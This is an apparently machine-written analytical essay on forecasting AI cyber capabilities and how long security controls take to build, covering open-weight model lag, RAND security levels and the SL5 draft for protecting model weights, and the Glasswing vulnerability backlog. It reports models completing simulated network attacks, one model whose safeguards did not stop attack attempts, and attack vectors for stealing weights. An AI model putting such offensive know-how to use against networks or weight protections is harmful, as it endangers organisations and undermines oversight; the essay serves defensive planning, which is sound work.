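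Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's attacks did not succeed against fully hardened targets, and its evasion score had barely moved. The evidence of rapid growth is therefore strongest for the many networks that nobody monitors closely, and still weak for those that are closely monitored.

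### General measures and why they can disagree

Measures of general AI ability offer a check on the cyber tests. METR, a research non-profit, estimates time horizons for software tasks. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included. METR's tasks are different from AISI's, so the agreement between their results makes it less likely that AISI's choice of tasks produced the trend. But both measure difficulty by how long people take, and a fault in that method could affect both results.

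METR's current tasks also can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, as METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). METR estimated that Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours, so its data can't show whether growth has sped up since the spring of 2026.

Epoch AI's general Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, so it depends less on any one of them. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch had earlier found a speed-up around April 2024, but the rate has been steady since then.

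A steady rise on such an index can still mean very fast progress. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, uses a similar scale for cyber skill. Each 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so if scores rise in a straight line over time, the odds grow exponentially.

AISI found that two models leapt above its trend, while Epoch finds a straight line, but they can both be right about acceleration. One reason is that a single skill can jump while the average of many skills hardly moves. On Epoch's own cyber index, for example, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend.

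The growth of a model's time horizon can also accelerate while a capability index rises at a constant rate. Suppose the index rises by one point a month. If a model needs five more points to get from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks, but only three more to get from eight hours to sixteen, the horizon's doubling time falls from five months to three. This could happen if long tasks mostly require skills that a model already needed for shorter ones. The starting date also affects whether growth appears to accelerate. Lyptus's figures show acceleration when the trend since 2019 is compared with the trend since 2024, but they may show none within the second period alone.

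A person planning a control should use the measure closest to the capability the control has to withstand. For attacks on software, this is a measure of cyber capability, even though general measures are based on more data. For the theft of a model, it is a general index or a measure of skill at AI research.

### Adding the diffusion lag

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones by matching two leading open-weight models with older closed models that performed similarly. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from another Chinese company, did about as well as one released five months before it. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven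 months older. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

This range slightly understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro lags behind closed models. On The Last Ones, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best at the time, so its lag there was longer than seven months. But AISI estimated that a full-length run cost only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, although this would not help if the model always got stuck at the same step.

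Most other estimates of the lag are similar. Lyptus put it at 5.7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's cyber index and finds a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's later GLM-5.3. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026. By December, the NCSC was citing AISI's estimate of a four-to-six-month lag in cyber.

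Two tests from November 2026 suggest that open-weight models' lag behind the frontier can be much shorter for some work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws that the security firm A Security had planted in web applications, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The firm gave each model a list of leads, ran it inside a system of the firm's own design, and tested nothing from Anthropic. The other test, by Vals, used simulated company networks. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, an article in Russian, reports that a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, while Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to trusted partners, completed 81%. These models were also following multi-step instructions. Open-weight models may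 be closer to the frontier when somebody has planned the attack for them, which is worrying because skilled criminals can do the planning themselves.

All these estimates start with an open-weight model and look back to the closed model it has matched. A defender who has just seen a new capability wants to know when an open-weight model will match it. *How far behind are open models?* notes this difference, and Epoch's figures show that it can matter. The average gap on the general index was eight points. If open-weight models gain 14 points a year, as the frontier has, they need about seven months to close that gap, not four.

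### Checking a dated prediction

In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, as AISI estimates, one should complete it between August and November.

One did so at about the start of that period, or slightly before it. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and report in an assessment last updated on 12 August that it completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. They also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed confirms that it later released them.

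By a stricter standard, Kimi K3 did not yet have this capability. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the leading American models reached step 28.5, and the two most reliable closed models had completed the network in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the leading models did so on about half of the 41 tasks. Its one completed attack on the network may also have been lucky, because a model with a true success rate of 5% would succeed at least once in ten attempts 40% of the time.

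AISI had warned that the lag it measured between open-weight and closed models might not hold for Mythos Preview, because the closed models in its comparison came out before the jump. If Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, as Epoch estimated, open-weight models improving at the old rate would need seven months on top of the usual 4 to 7, and would match Mythos between March and June 2027. This estimate is rough because it adds AISI's lag to a lead that Epoch measured on another scale, and the uncertainty in Epoch's figure alone could move it by several months.

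So the answer depends on how many failures the attacker can tolerate. An attacker who can tolerate many could have used Kimi K3 on poorly defended networks in the summer of 2026, while one who can't has to wait for a model that succeeds most of the time.

In the next prediction of this kind, Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber capabilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's "during 2027", Help Net Security reports. His lag of four to six months, counted from GPT-6 Astra's launch in September 2026, gives a narrower window of January to March 2027. AISI measures the lag between model releases, so counting from the December announcement of the Zero Energy result would put the expected date about three months too late.

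## Estimating how long a control takes to build

The timing test also needs the control's lead time, which is usually harder to estimate than the growth of AI capability. AISI can rerun its tests on every new model, but hardly anyone has built a data centre to withstand attacks by the most capable states, so anyone estimating the lead time has to work from smaller parts of the project.

### Finding the longest chain of steps

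Most large security projects involve research, design, procurement, construction, staffing, testing and adoption. Adding up the durations of these steps overestimates the lead time, because some of them can happen at the same time. The lead time is the duration of the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another.

Here are hypothetical figures for a secure data centre:

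| Step | Work | Months | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Show that the planned isolation works | 3 | Nothing |
| Design | Settle the requirements for building, chips and staff | 3 | Research |
| Procurement | A chip maker designs and supplies chips with the required features | 24 | Design |
| Construction | Get permits and build a shielded building | 20 | Design |
| Staffing | Hire and vet the people who will work there | 10 | Design |
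| Testing | Install the chips, try to break in and fix what fails | 3 | Chips, building and staff |
| Adoption | Move the models and the researchers' work to the site | 3 | Testing |

The steps add up to 66 months, but the project takes 36 because the longest chain of steps runs through the chips (3 + 3 + 24 + 3 + 3). The chain through the building takes 32 months and the chain through the staff takes 22. Vetting people twice as fast would save no time. Getting the chips six months sooner would save only four months, because the building chain would then be the longest.

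These figures assume no delays. Suppose the chips, the building and the staff each have an 80% chance of being ready by month 30. If delays to one don't affect the others, the chance that all three are ready is 0.8³, or about 51%. So even someone who estimates each step fairly well will tend to underestimate how long the whole project will take. The time similar projects took is a good check, because it includes delays nobody planned for.

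It also helps to ask which steps money can shorten. A company can hire more builders or pay for more background checks, but even with unlimited funding it can't reliably predict how long a research problem will take if nobody knows how to solve it.

Controls can take anywhere from days to years to build. A company can turn on automatic screen locking within days, because an administrator only has to change a setting. Restricting access to a sensitive system usually takes months, because somebody has to find out who uses it and give those people another way to do their jobs. Setting up a staff vetting programme also takes months. Chip features and shielded buildings take years because other firms have to design and make them. These are rough durations for a single company. Even a new setting can take years to reach thousands of organisations.

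### Five levels of protection for model weights

Protecting model weights is a useful case because researchers have worked out in detail what it would require. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. They include exploiting unpatched software, cracking passwords, bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. Protection against one category does little against the others, so a company could fix every flaw in its software and still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

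RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a Security Level for each:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, automatic screen locks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
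| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of all the levels below it, and the cost rises steeply towards the top. RAND normally advises companies to finish one level before spending heavily on the next. But it advises a company that has to climb several levels within a few years to start the slow measures of the higher levels while still working on the lower ones. The hypothetical project has to order its chips before the building is finished for the same reason.

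In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected it would probably need help from the national security community. RAND wrote that some of the work "may require years to implement", but the study's main chapters do not estimate how many years it would take to reach SL5.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two levels. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against every attacker, which would leave a company already at SL3 with nothing more to build. Others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Estimating a lead time for SL5 therefore requires first deciding what SL5 has to include.

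### What the SL5 draft would have companies build

The SL5 draft that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The attacker works for years, can spend up to $1 billion, and can use a state's infrastructure and the access that state has built up over decades. The draft is meant mainly for an AI company close to fully automating AI research.

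Such a company would train and run its protected models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of this network that are each inside a single facility. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed could run in an enclave, so researchers could not write and try out code there. Experiments designed by a protected model would run in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network.

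Hardware would also limit how much data can leave an enclave each second. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is 10 kilobytes per second. Copying the weights out would take more than six years, even if nobody noticed the theft. But all users outside the enclave would have to share about 1,700 words of plain text per second. A limit of one megabyte per second would allow a hundred times as much text, but a thief could copy the weights in 23 days. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a limit, because it depends on the size of the model and the expected attacker.

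The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would do little to prevent theft and would seriously harm legitimate work. The limits also don't protect research ideas. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that an algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code, which would get through even the tighter limit in a fraction of a second.

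AI accelerators, the chips that train and run the models, would have to protect the weights even from an attacker who controlled the surrounding computer or had physical access to the chip. They would need to control access to their own memory, encrypt their links to other chips, reject unsigned code and resist tampering. Current products fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor for part of this protection, and Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial chip makers do not plan for physical attacks.

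The buildings would follow American rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. They would have interlocking doors that admit one person at a time, shielding that stops radio signals from leaking out, and generally no windows. Staff would fall into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level could enter without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times.

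### Which items are slow, and which are undecided

Thiergart and colleagues call three kinds of work long-lead: constructing facilities, procuring hardware and developing an organisation's capabilities, such as its vetting programme. Chips with new security features take a long time to get because the maker has to include those features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. A customer who asks for them later has to wait for another design. Builders should plan shielding before construction starts. Vetting at the highest level needs trained interviewers and legal work, and perhaps also access to government information that companies do not have now.

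The draft gives reasons for long lead times but hardly any durations. It says chip security features take "years to develop" and gives no figures for buildings or vetting. It also says that having SL5 available by 2028 or 2029 requires starting now, which suggests a lead time of roughly two to four years from March 2026. However, those dates are a target, and nobody has published a step-by-step schedule that adds up to them.

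In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that the work needed to happen within one to two years and that the industry was "probably about three years late". If she meant that the work should have started three years earlier, the implied lead time is four to five years. This is somewhat longer than the draft suggests, and both figures come from the same small group of people.

Even the target may be too late by the Task Force's own reasoning. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated AI researchers by 2028. If OpenAI is right and SL5 becomes available only at the end of 2029, SL5 will arrive at least a year after the situation it was designed for begins.

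Some requirements are also still undecided, which can delay everything that depends on them. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and an architect can't finish the plans until somebody decides. They don't know whether chips with the required features will be available in time. They are also unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough or companies will need government help, possibly including new laws.

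Data screening is the hardest item to schedule. The SL5 draft tells companies to check all incoming data for material meant to corrupt or manipulate their models, but concedes that nobody can yet do this reliably against a sophisticated attacker. In 2024, RAND had deliberately avoided measures that depended on novel research. An estimate for the whole SL5 draft has to either leave screening out or guess when researchers will make a breakthrough.

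### Where AI companies stand now

The remaining lead time also depends on how much a company has already done. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier AI companies were finishing SL2 and becoming solid at SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 and some were far behind. This was her own judgement, and she noted that the companies do not publish this information. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, estimates that frontier AI companies are at roughly SL3.

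The two estimates come from different people and could both be true even if companies' security hadn't improved, so they don't show that companies climb about one level a year and will reach SL5 in 2028. The later levels are also much harder to reach than the earlier ones. A company can get from SL2 to SL3 largely by managing its staff and software better, but it can't reach a level that needs a new chip until a supplier has designed one.

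Companies may not be aiming for SL5. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, an article on the blog AI Lab Watch, reports that Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends roughly SL4 for models that have largely replaced people in AI research. The Task Force wants SL5 at about that point. So two people could agree on how fast AI is advancing and how long each measure takes, and still disagree about whether DeepMind is late.

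### Preparing early so that the decision can wait

The Task Force wants companies to do the slow work first so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of choosing to, which it calls "optionality". *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's web page about the project, gives a range of three to six months.

Suppose the hypothetical data centre, with its lead time of 36 months, has to be working by January 2030. A company that has prepared nothing has to commit itself by January 2027. A company that has already completed the first 30 months' worth of work has its chips, building and staff, and only testing and adoption remain. It can wait until July 2029, which is 30 months later. In general:

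last safe decision date = date of need − work remaining on the longest chain

Waiting is valuable because it lets the company learn more about the threat. If AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months held, time horizons would double about six times between January 2027 and July 2029.

Keeping the option open lets a company postpone the decision to use a control, but it does not shorten the time needed to build it. Preparation still has to start by January 2027, so a company that hears "six months" and waits until 2029 would start too late.

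Preparation also has to cover every slow step. If the company gets its chips and building ready but leaves the vetting until the end, it still has 16 months of work left (10 + 3 + 3), and its last safe decision date moves earlier, to September 2028.

Keeping the option open costs money too. Under the draft, staff at the highest sensitivity level need rescreening every 13 months, so people vetted 30 months before the switch would be rescreened twice before it happens. The chips may also be out of date by the time the company needs them. And if the threat never arrives, the company will have paid for a building it did not need. Governments have to weigh the same possibility whenever they prepare early.

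Six months is a goal that no company has tested. If the switch took nine months, a company that decided to switch in July 2029 would be three months late. A company could reduce this risk by rehearsing the switch with a less valuable model.

### Whether this slows AI development

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expected that his proposed national programme would not in itself slow AI progress. This is plausible for the preparation, because a company can order chips with better security features and put up a shielded building while its researchers keep training models elsewhere.

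It is much less plausible for the switch itself. Under the SL5 draft, a company could not connect its weight enclaves over a network. Anything above the outbound limit would have to travel between sites on encrypted drives. This would make it very hard to train one model across several data centres, because the sites constantly have to exchange updates. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training "may prove infeasible". Their only alternative, which they call speculative, is to exchange updates once a day on physical media.

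Some companies depend on training models across multiple sites. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes how Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model together in almost real time. Companies do this partly because a single site can't supply enough power and cooling. Under the draft's rules, they would have to find one site large enough or train differently. A company that wants to keep the option of SL5 open therefore has to consider these rules when deciding where to build, years before any switch to SL5.

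The restriction guards against attackers intercepting traffic between sites, which Guo and Tomlinson warn can happen. Thiergart and colleagues treat whether encrypted long-distance connections could be safe enough as an open question and ask for evidence. If they could be, security would hinder AI development much less.

Distributed training is only one of the drawbacks. Thiergart said in her talk that the strict separation of information usual in secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She also asked whether a company at SL5 could still run its models for users. These drawbacks put the optionality calculation at risk, because a company that expects to fall behind its rivals when it switches has a strong reason to delay the decision past the last safe date.

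### Waiting for a standard

Writing a standard also takes time. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. A year later, on 27 July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first public draft of SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, and invited comments until 25 September. Guo and Tomlinson report that AI data centres still have no established security standards of their own. Their draft analyses threats and makes basic recommendations to prepare for guidelines that NIST has yet to write.

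The draft covers only the computing environment, meaning the systems that store data, run AI workloads and control access to them. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. These include nearly everything that the SL5 draft describes as slow to build. Builders need guidance on those slow items earliest, but it may be among the last to arrive.

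NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which advises organisations on the cybersecurity risks that come with AI, gives a rough idea of the pace. NIST released a concept paper in February 2025, held a workshop that April, and had a preliminary draft after about a year's work. If NIST's data centre guidelines take as long, builders will have a preliminary version in the middle of 2027 and a final one later.

Writing the standard lengthens the lead time only if companies wait for it before they build. A company could build to existing government rules, as the SL5 Task Force suggests, and accept the risk that the final standard will require something else. Companies that want government contracts have more reason to wait. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that SP 800-239 is voluntary for private firms but that earlier NIST publications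 became contract requirements.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start than to add later, and that adding them later is sometimes impossible. Delay is therefore expensive while companies are building data centres at a record rate. IAPS recommends writing a standard in phases, starting with current best practice and moving on to protection against states. This would produce something useful quickly, but the requirements for shielding and chips, which take longest to carry out, would come last. The SL5 Task Force instead began by publishing the requirements that take a long time to carry out.

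### Who supplies the estimates

Most people who estimate these lead times stand to gain from a high or a low estimate. The Task Force writes standards, builds prototypes and advises AI companies, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, the Foresight Institute's profile of the group's senior director. Long lead times make that work more urgent, although the specialists who helped with the Task Force's draft are well placed to judge how long the lead times are.

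Whether an AI company benefits from a long or short estimate depends on its situation. It benefits from saying the work takes many years if a government proposes a deadline, and from believing it can add security quickly later if nobody is pressing it. Among suppliers, a chip maker may quote a long time for a feature few customers want, while a builder competing for a contract may promise to finish early.

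The published sources also agree partly because the same people wrote them. Nevo was the first author of RAND's 2024 study and later proposed the national programme. He also worked on *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which advises organisations that may one day need the highest protection to plan buildings, vetting programmes and supplier checks now. Brass-Gershovich also co-wrote the IAPS report, and three experts whom RAND thanked in 2024 contributed to the SL5 draft. These people may well be right, but their agreement is closer to one informed opinion than to several independent estimates.

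Dated records of finished work would be better evidence. They could show when a customer asked a chip maker for a security feature and when the first working chips arrived, how long a shielded facility took from first plans to approval, or how many months new employees spent in vetting. The SL5 draft contains no such records, so its claim that companies have to start now rests on its writers' experience.

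## Checking whether software defenders are falling behind

Unlike secure data centres, ordinary software has dated records of finished work. Organisations fix vulnerabilities every day, and several companies and agencies record when a patch came out and when attackers first used the flaw. These records make it possible to check whether defenders are already falling behind, but each number describes only one stage of the work.

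### From discovery to exploitation

Maintainers are the people responsible for a program's code. In open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, they are often volunteers. A vulnerability can pass through six stages:

| Stage | What happens | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A person or an AI model finds a possible flaw | New findings per month, and how much searching produced them |
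| Checking | Someone reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is | Share that are real, and how many are still unchecked |
| Disclosure | The finder tells the maintainers privately | Confirmed flaws that the maintainers haven't heard about |
| Patch | The maintainers write and release a fix | Share fixed within, say, 90 days of the report |
| Installation | Each owner installs the fix | Share of machines still vulnerable after a week, a month and a year |
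| Exploitation | An attacker uses the flaw | Number of flaws used, and the date of first use |

A backlog grows when valid findings arrive faster than fixes:

backlog at the end = backlog at the start + new valid findings − fixes

Findings also leave the backlog when maintainers identify them as duplicates or decide not to fix them. Maintainers can fix more flaws every month and still fall further behind if new findings increase faster.

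The flaws in a backlog were in the software before anyone found them, so a growing backlog harms users only if attackers find and use the same flaws before the fixes are in place.

### Glasswing in May 2026

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, has produced an unusually well documented backlog. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,019 findings, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% of the findings they checked to be real flaws, and 62.4% to be real flaws of high or critical severity.

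Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. It said the number was low because most reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded, partly by worthless AI-written bug reports from other people. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic's reporting was also a bottleneck. Another 827 confirmed serious flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them, 11 for every one that maintainers had patched. This backlog at least partly explains the shortage of patches that Schneier found suspicious.

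Anthropic also wrote that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average can hardly cover all the flaws it reported. Garrity estimates in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic sent its reports over about 60 days. If it sent them at an even pace, about three quarters were more than two weeks old by 22 May, yet maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws. The average probably covers only flaws that already had a patch, which leaves out the slower ones that were still unpatched.

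### What the September audit found

Patrick Garrity is a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that sells information about which vulnerabilities attackers use. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (September 2026), he compared Anthropic's claims with its disclosure ledger, a public list of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 were in the ledger. Of the flaws in the ledger, Anthropic had reported 2,096 to maintainers without confirming a fix. It listed 202 as fixed, 245 as withdrawn, 191 as not yet reported and 2 as duplicates.

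Anthropic's own dashboard, however, showed 421 fixes. Garrity suspects that AI helped compile the ledger and that nobody reviewed it enough. The ledger may also be slow to show fixes because Anthropic hides most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends.

The share of flaws fixed depends on what one divides by, and also on which count of fixes one believes:

| Fixes as a share of | Number | With the ledger's 202 fixes | With the dashboard's 421 fixes |
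|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Ledger entries | 2,736 | 7.4% | 15.4% |
| Flaws fixed, or reported and still open | 2,298 | 8.8% | 18.3% |

The most alarming figure, 0.8%, measures how far the whole process had got, and most of the findings it is based on had never reached a maintainer. The last row is the best one for judging maintainers, but it mixes reports from spring with reports from the previous week. The share of each month's reports fixed within 90 days would be fairer to them.

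Anthropic projected that 3,900 of the 6,202 findings the model had rated serious, or 63%, would prove to be both real and serious. Many of the rest would be real but less serious. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerability Finding* uses the wrong denominator when it divides 3,900 by 23,019 and puts the share of genuine findings in May at about 17%.

Garrity also compared severity ratings for findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them serious, and the maintainers only 51.3%. The maintainers may be a little lenient about their own code, but they also know which parts of it an attacker can reach. A headline count of serious flaws based on the model's ratings could therefore be nearly twice as high as it should be.

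He is less convincing when he uses the withdrawals to question Anthropic's claim that over 90% of checked findings are real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a withdrawn finding may have duplicated a known issue, or that someone may have edited its details and given it a new entry, and neither reason means the flaw isn't real. But the company's "true positives" include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, so the rate can be accurate and still overstate how much useful work the model has done.

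Both companies have something to sell. Anthropic sells AI models and a tool for finding and fixing flaws, so it benefits when its discoveries sound impressive. VulnCheck benefits when customers conclude that raw counts of flaws are a poor guide and that they need to know which flaws attackers use. But anyone can check most of Garrity's arithmetic against the public ledger.

### Whether the backlog is growing

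Two readings of the dashboard, taken more than five months apart, show the direction of change. The May figures below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, and the November figures come from the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Both sets cover flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
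| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the number without a patch tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent about 150 new reports a week, and maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week. They would have had to patch flaws six to seven times as fast to keep the backlog from growing.

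Some of these reports are wrong. By November Anthropic had sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an outside check. If half of the unchecked reports were false at both dates, the backlog would still have tripled, from about 930 to about 2,850. Anthropic had also removed duplicates from its November totals, so the growth may be slightly larger than it looks.

The backlog of flaws that reviewers had confirmed but Anthropic had not yet reported grew just as fast, from about 1,260 to about 4,150, although some of those are duplicates. Anthropic attributes the delay to limited capacity.

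Much of the growth in the maintainers' backlog came from reporting to more projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post that preserves the dashboard's May text, gives a count of 281 projects. By November there were 680. The average number of unpatched reports per project rose by about a quarter over the same period, from 5.3 to 6.6. The total backlog tripled, but the burden on a typical maintainer grew much less, at least from this one source of reports.

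The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that AI produces vulnerability reports faster than people can check them, and that the excess has forced some bug bounty programmes to close, including curl's. A maintainer who closes such a programme may miss a report of a dangerous flaw among the worthless ones.

### Owners who fix their own code

Organisations that search their own code have fixed flaws much faster. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. This was almost three times as many as the maintainers of all 281 open-source projects had patched by 22 May. Businesses using Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model, Opus 4.7.

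Anthropic's explanation is that owners can change their own code, while an open-source fix usually needs a volunteer and a careful private exchange between strangers. Mozilla also has paid engineers who know Firefox well. If these differences are the main reason for the delay, more money and staff for maintainers would reduce the backlog.

The reports of these successes also omit what share of the discovered flaws was fixed. The Shostack + Friends Blog points out that, for the 2,100 fixes, Anthropic does not say how many flaws the tool found or how many the businesses already knew about. Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by May, but Anthropic published no total for how many they had fixed.

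### When a backlog does harm

Attackers can use a flaw in the backlog only if they find it too. This is plausible because different searchers do find the same flaws. Garrity identified 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that somebody else had found them first. In June he had estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report everything it had found by then, and he expected other people with AI tools to find many of the same flaws in the meantime.

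Withholding a flaw's details is therefore risky. It protects users as long as attackers don't know about the flaw, but if they do, it only keeps users from taking precautions. The industry's convention is to publish the details 90 days after the flaw's discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one is ready sooner. By July, more than 150 of Anthropic's findings had passed their deadline without publication, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

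So far there is little sign of attackers using the same flaws. By July, 126 of Glasswing's findings were listed in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of software flaws. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only one, in the website software Ghost. It also examined 1,061 published flaws that people at Anthropic and elsewhere had found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. This is about the same as the rate for all published flaws, so flaws found with AI do not seem more likely to be attacked than others.

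The count is only partly reassuring, because most of these flaws had been public for just a few months, and attackers often take longer than that to exploit one. It also leaves out every flaw that is still private. If a spy agency had found one and used it carefully, nobody would have recorded the attack.

### How fast organisations install patches

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers have definitely used. Any organisation should fix these first. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43.

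Organisations may have been doing as much patching as before. The median organisation had 16 of these flaws to patch, up from 11 a year earlier, according to CISO Platform. Multiplying each number by the share fixed gives about 4.2 flaws fixed in both years, which would leave a larger backlog. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but it fits Verizon's explanation that there was more to patch.

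The security company Qualys supplied the data, more than a billion anonymised records from four yearly editions. Abbasi (2026), writing for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, says defenders are "running harder than ever, and still falling behind". Qualys sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, so it would gain from this conclusion. In the same data, organisations had become quicker in each edition from 2022 to 2025. The latest figures sharply reverse that improvement, but one year is too little to establish a long-term trend.

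AI bug-hunting did not cause this reversal. Verizon's data end in late 2025, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that this was before the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. Some defenders were falling behind before Mythos Preview existed, and they now have more patches to install.

### How fast attackers use flaws

In Verizon's sample of more than 22,000 breaches, 31% began with an attacker exploiting a vulnerability and 13% with stolen or guessed credentials. Exploits ranked first for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives almost the same share for exploits in the intrusions that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. But exploits have been the most common way in for six years running in Mandiant's cases, so the problem looks older there. In both samples, about two thirds of attackers got in some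 other way, which perfect patching would not have blocked.

One type of attack's share of the total can also rise while the number of attacks falls. If burglars who once picked locks give up, a larger percentage of the remaining burglaries will be through windows, even if burglars break no more windows.

According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to an estimated −7 days in 2025. The mean is negative because attackers used some flaws before there was a patch. A mean can be negative even if most patches arrive in time, so this figure doesn't show that a patch now typically arrives a week too late. Suppose attackers used two flaws 100 days before their patches and eight others 15 days after. The mean would be −8 days, even though owners had two weeks to patch eight of the ten flaws.

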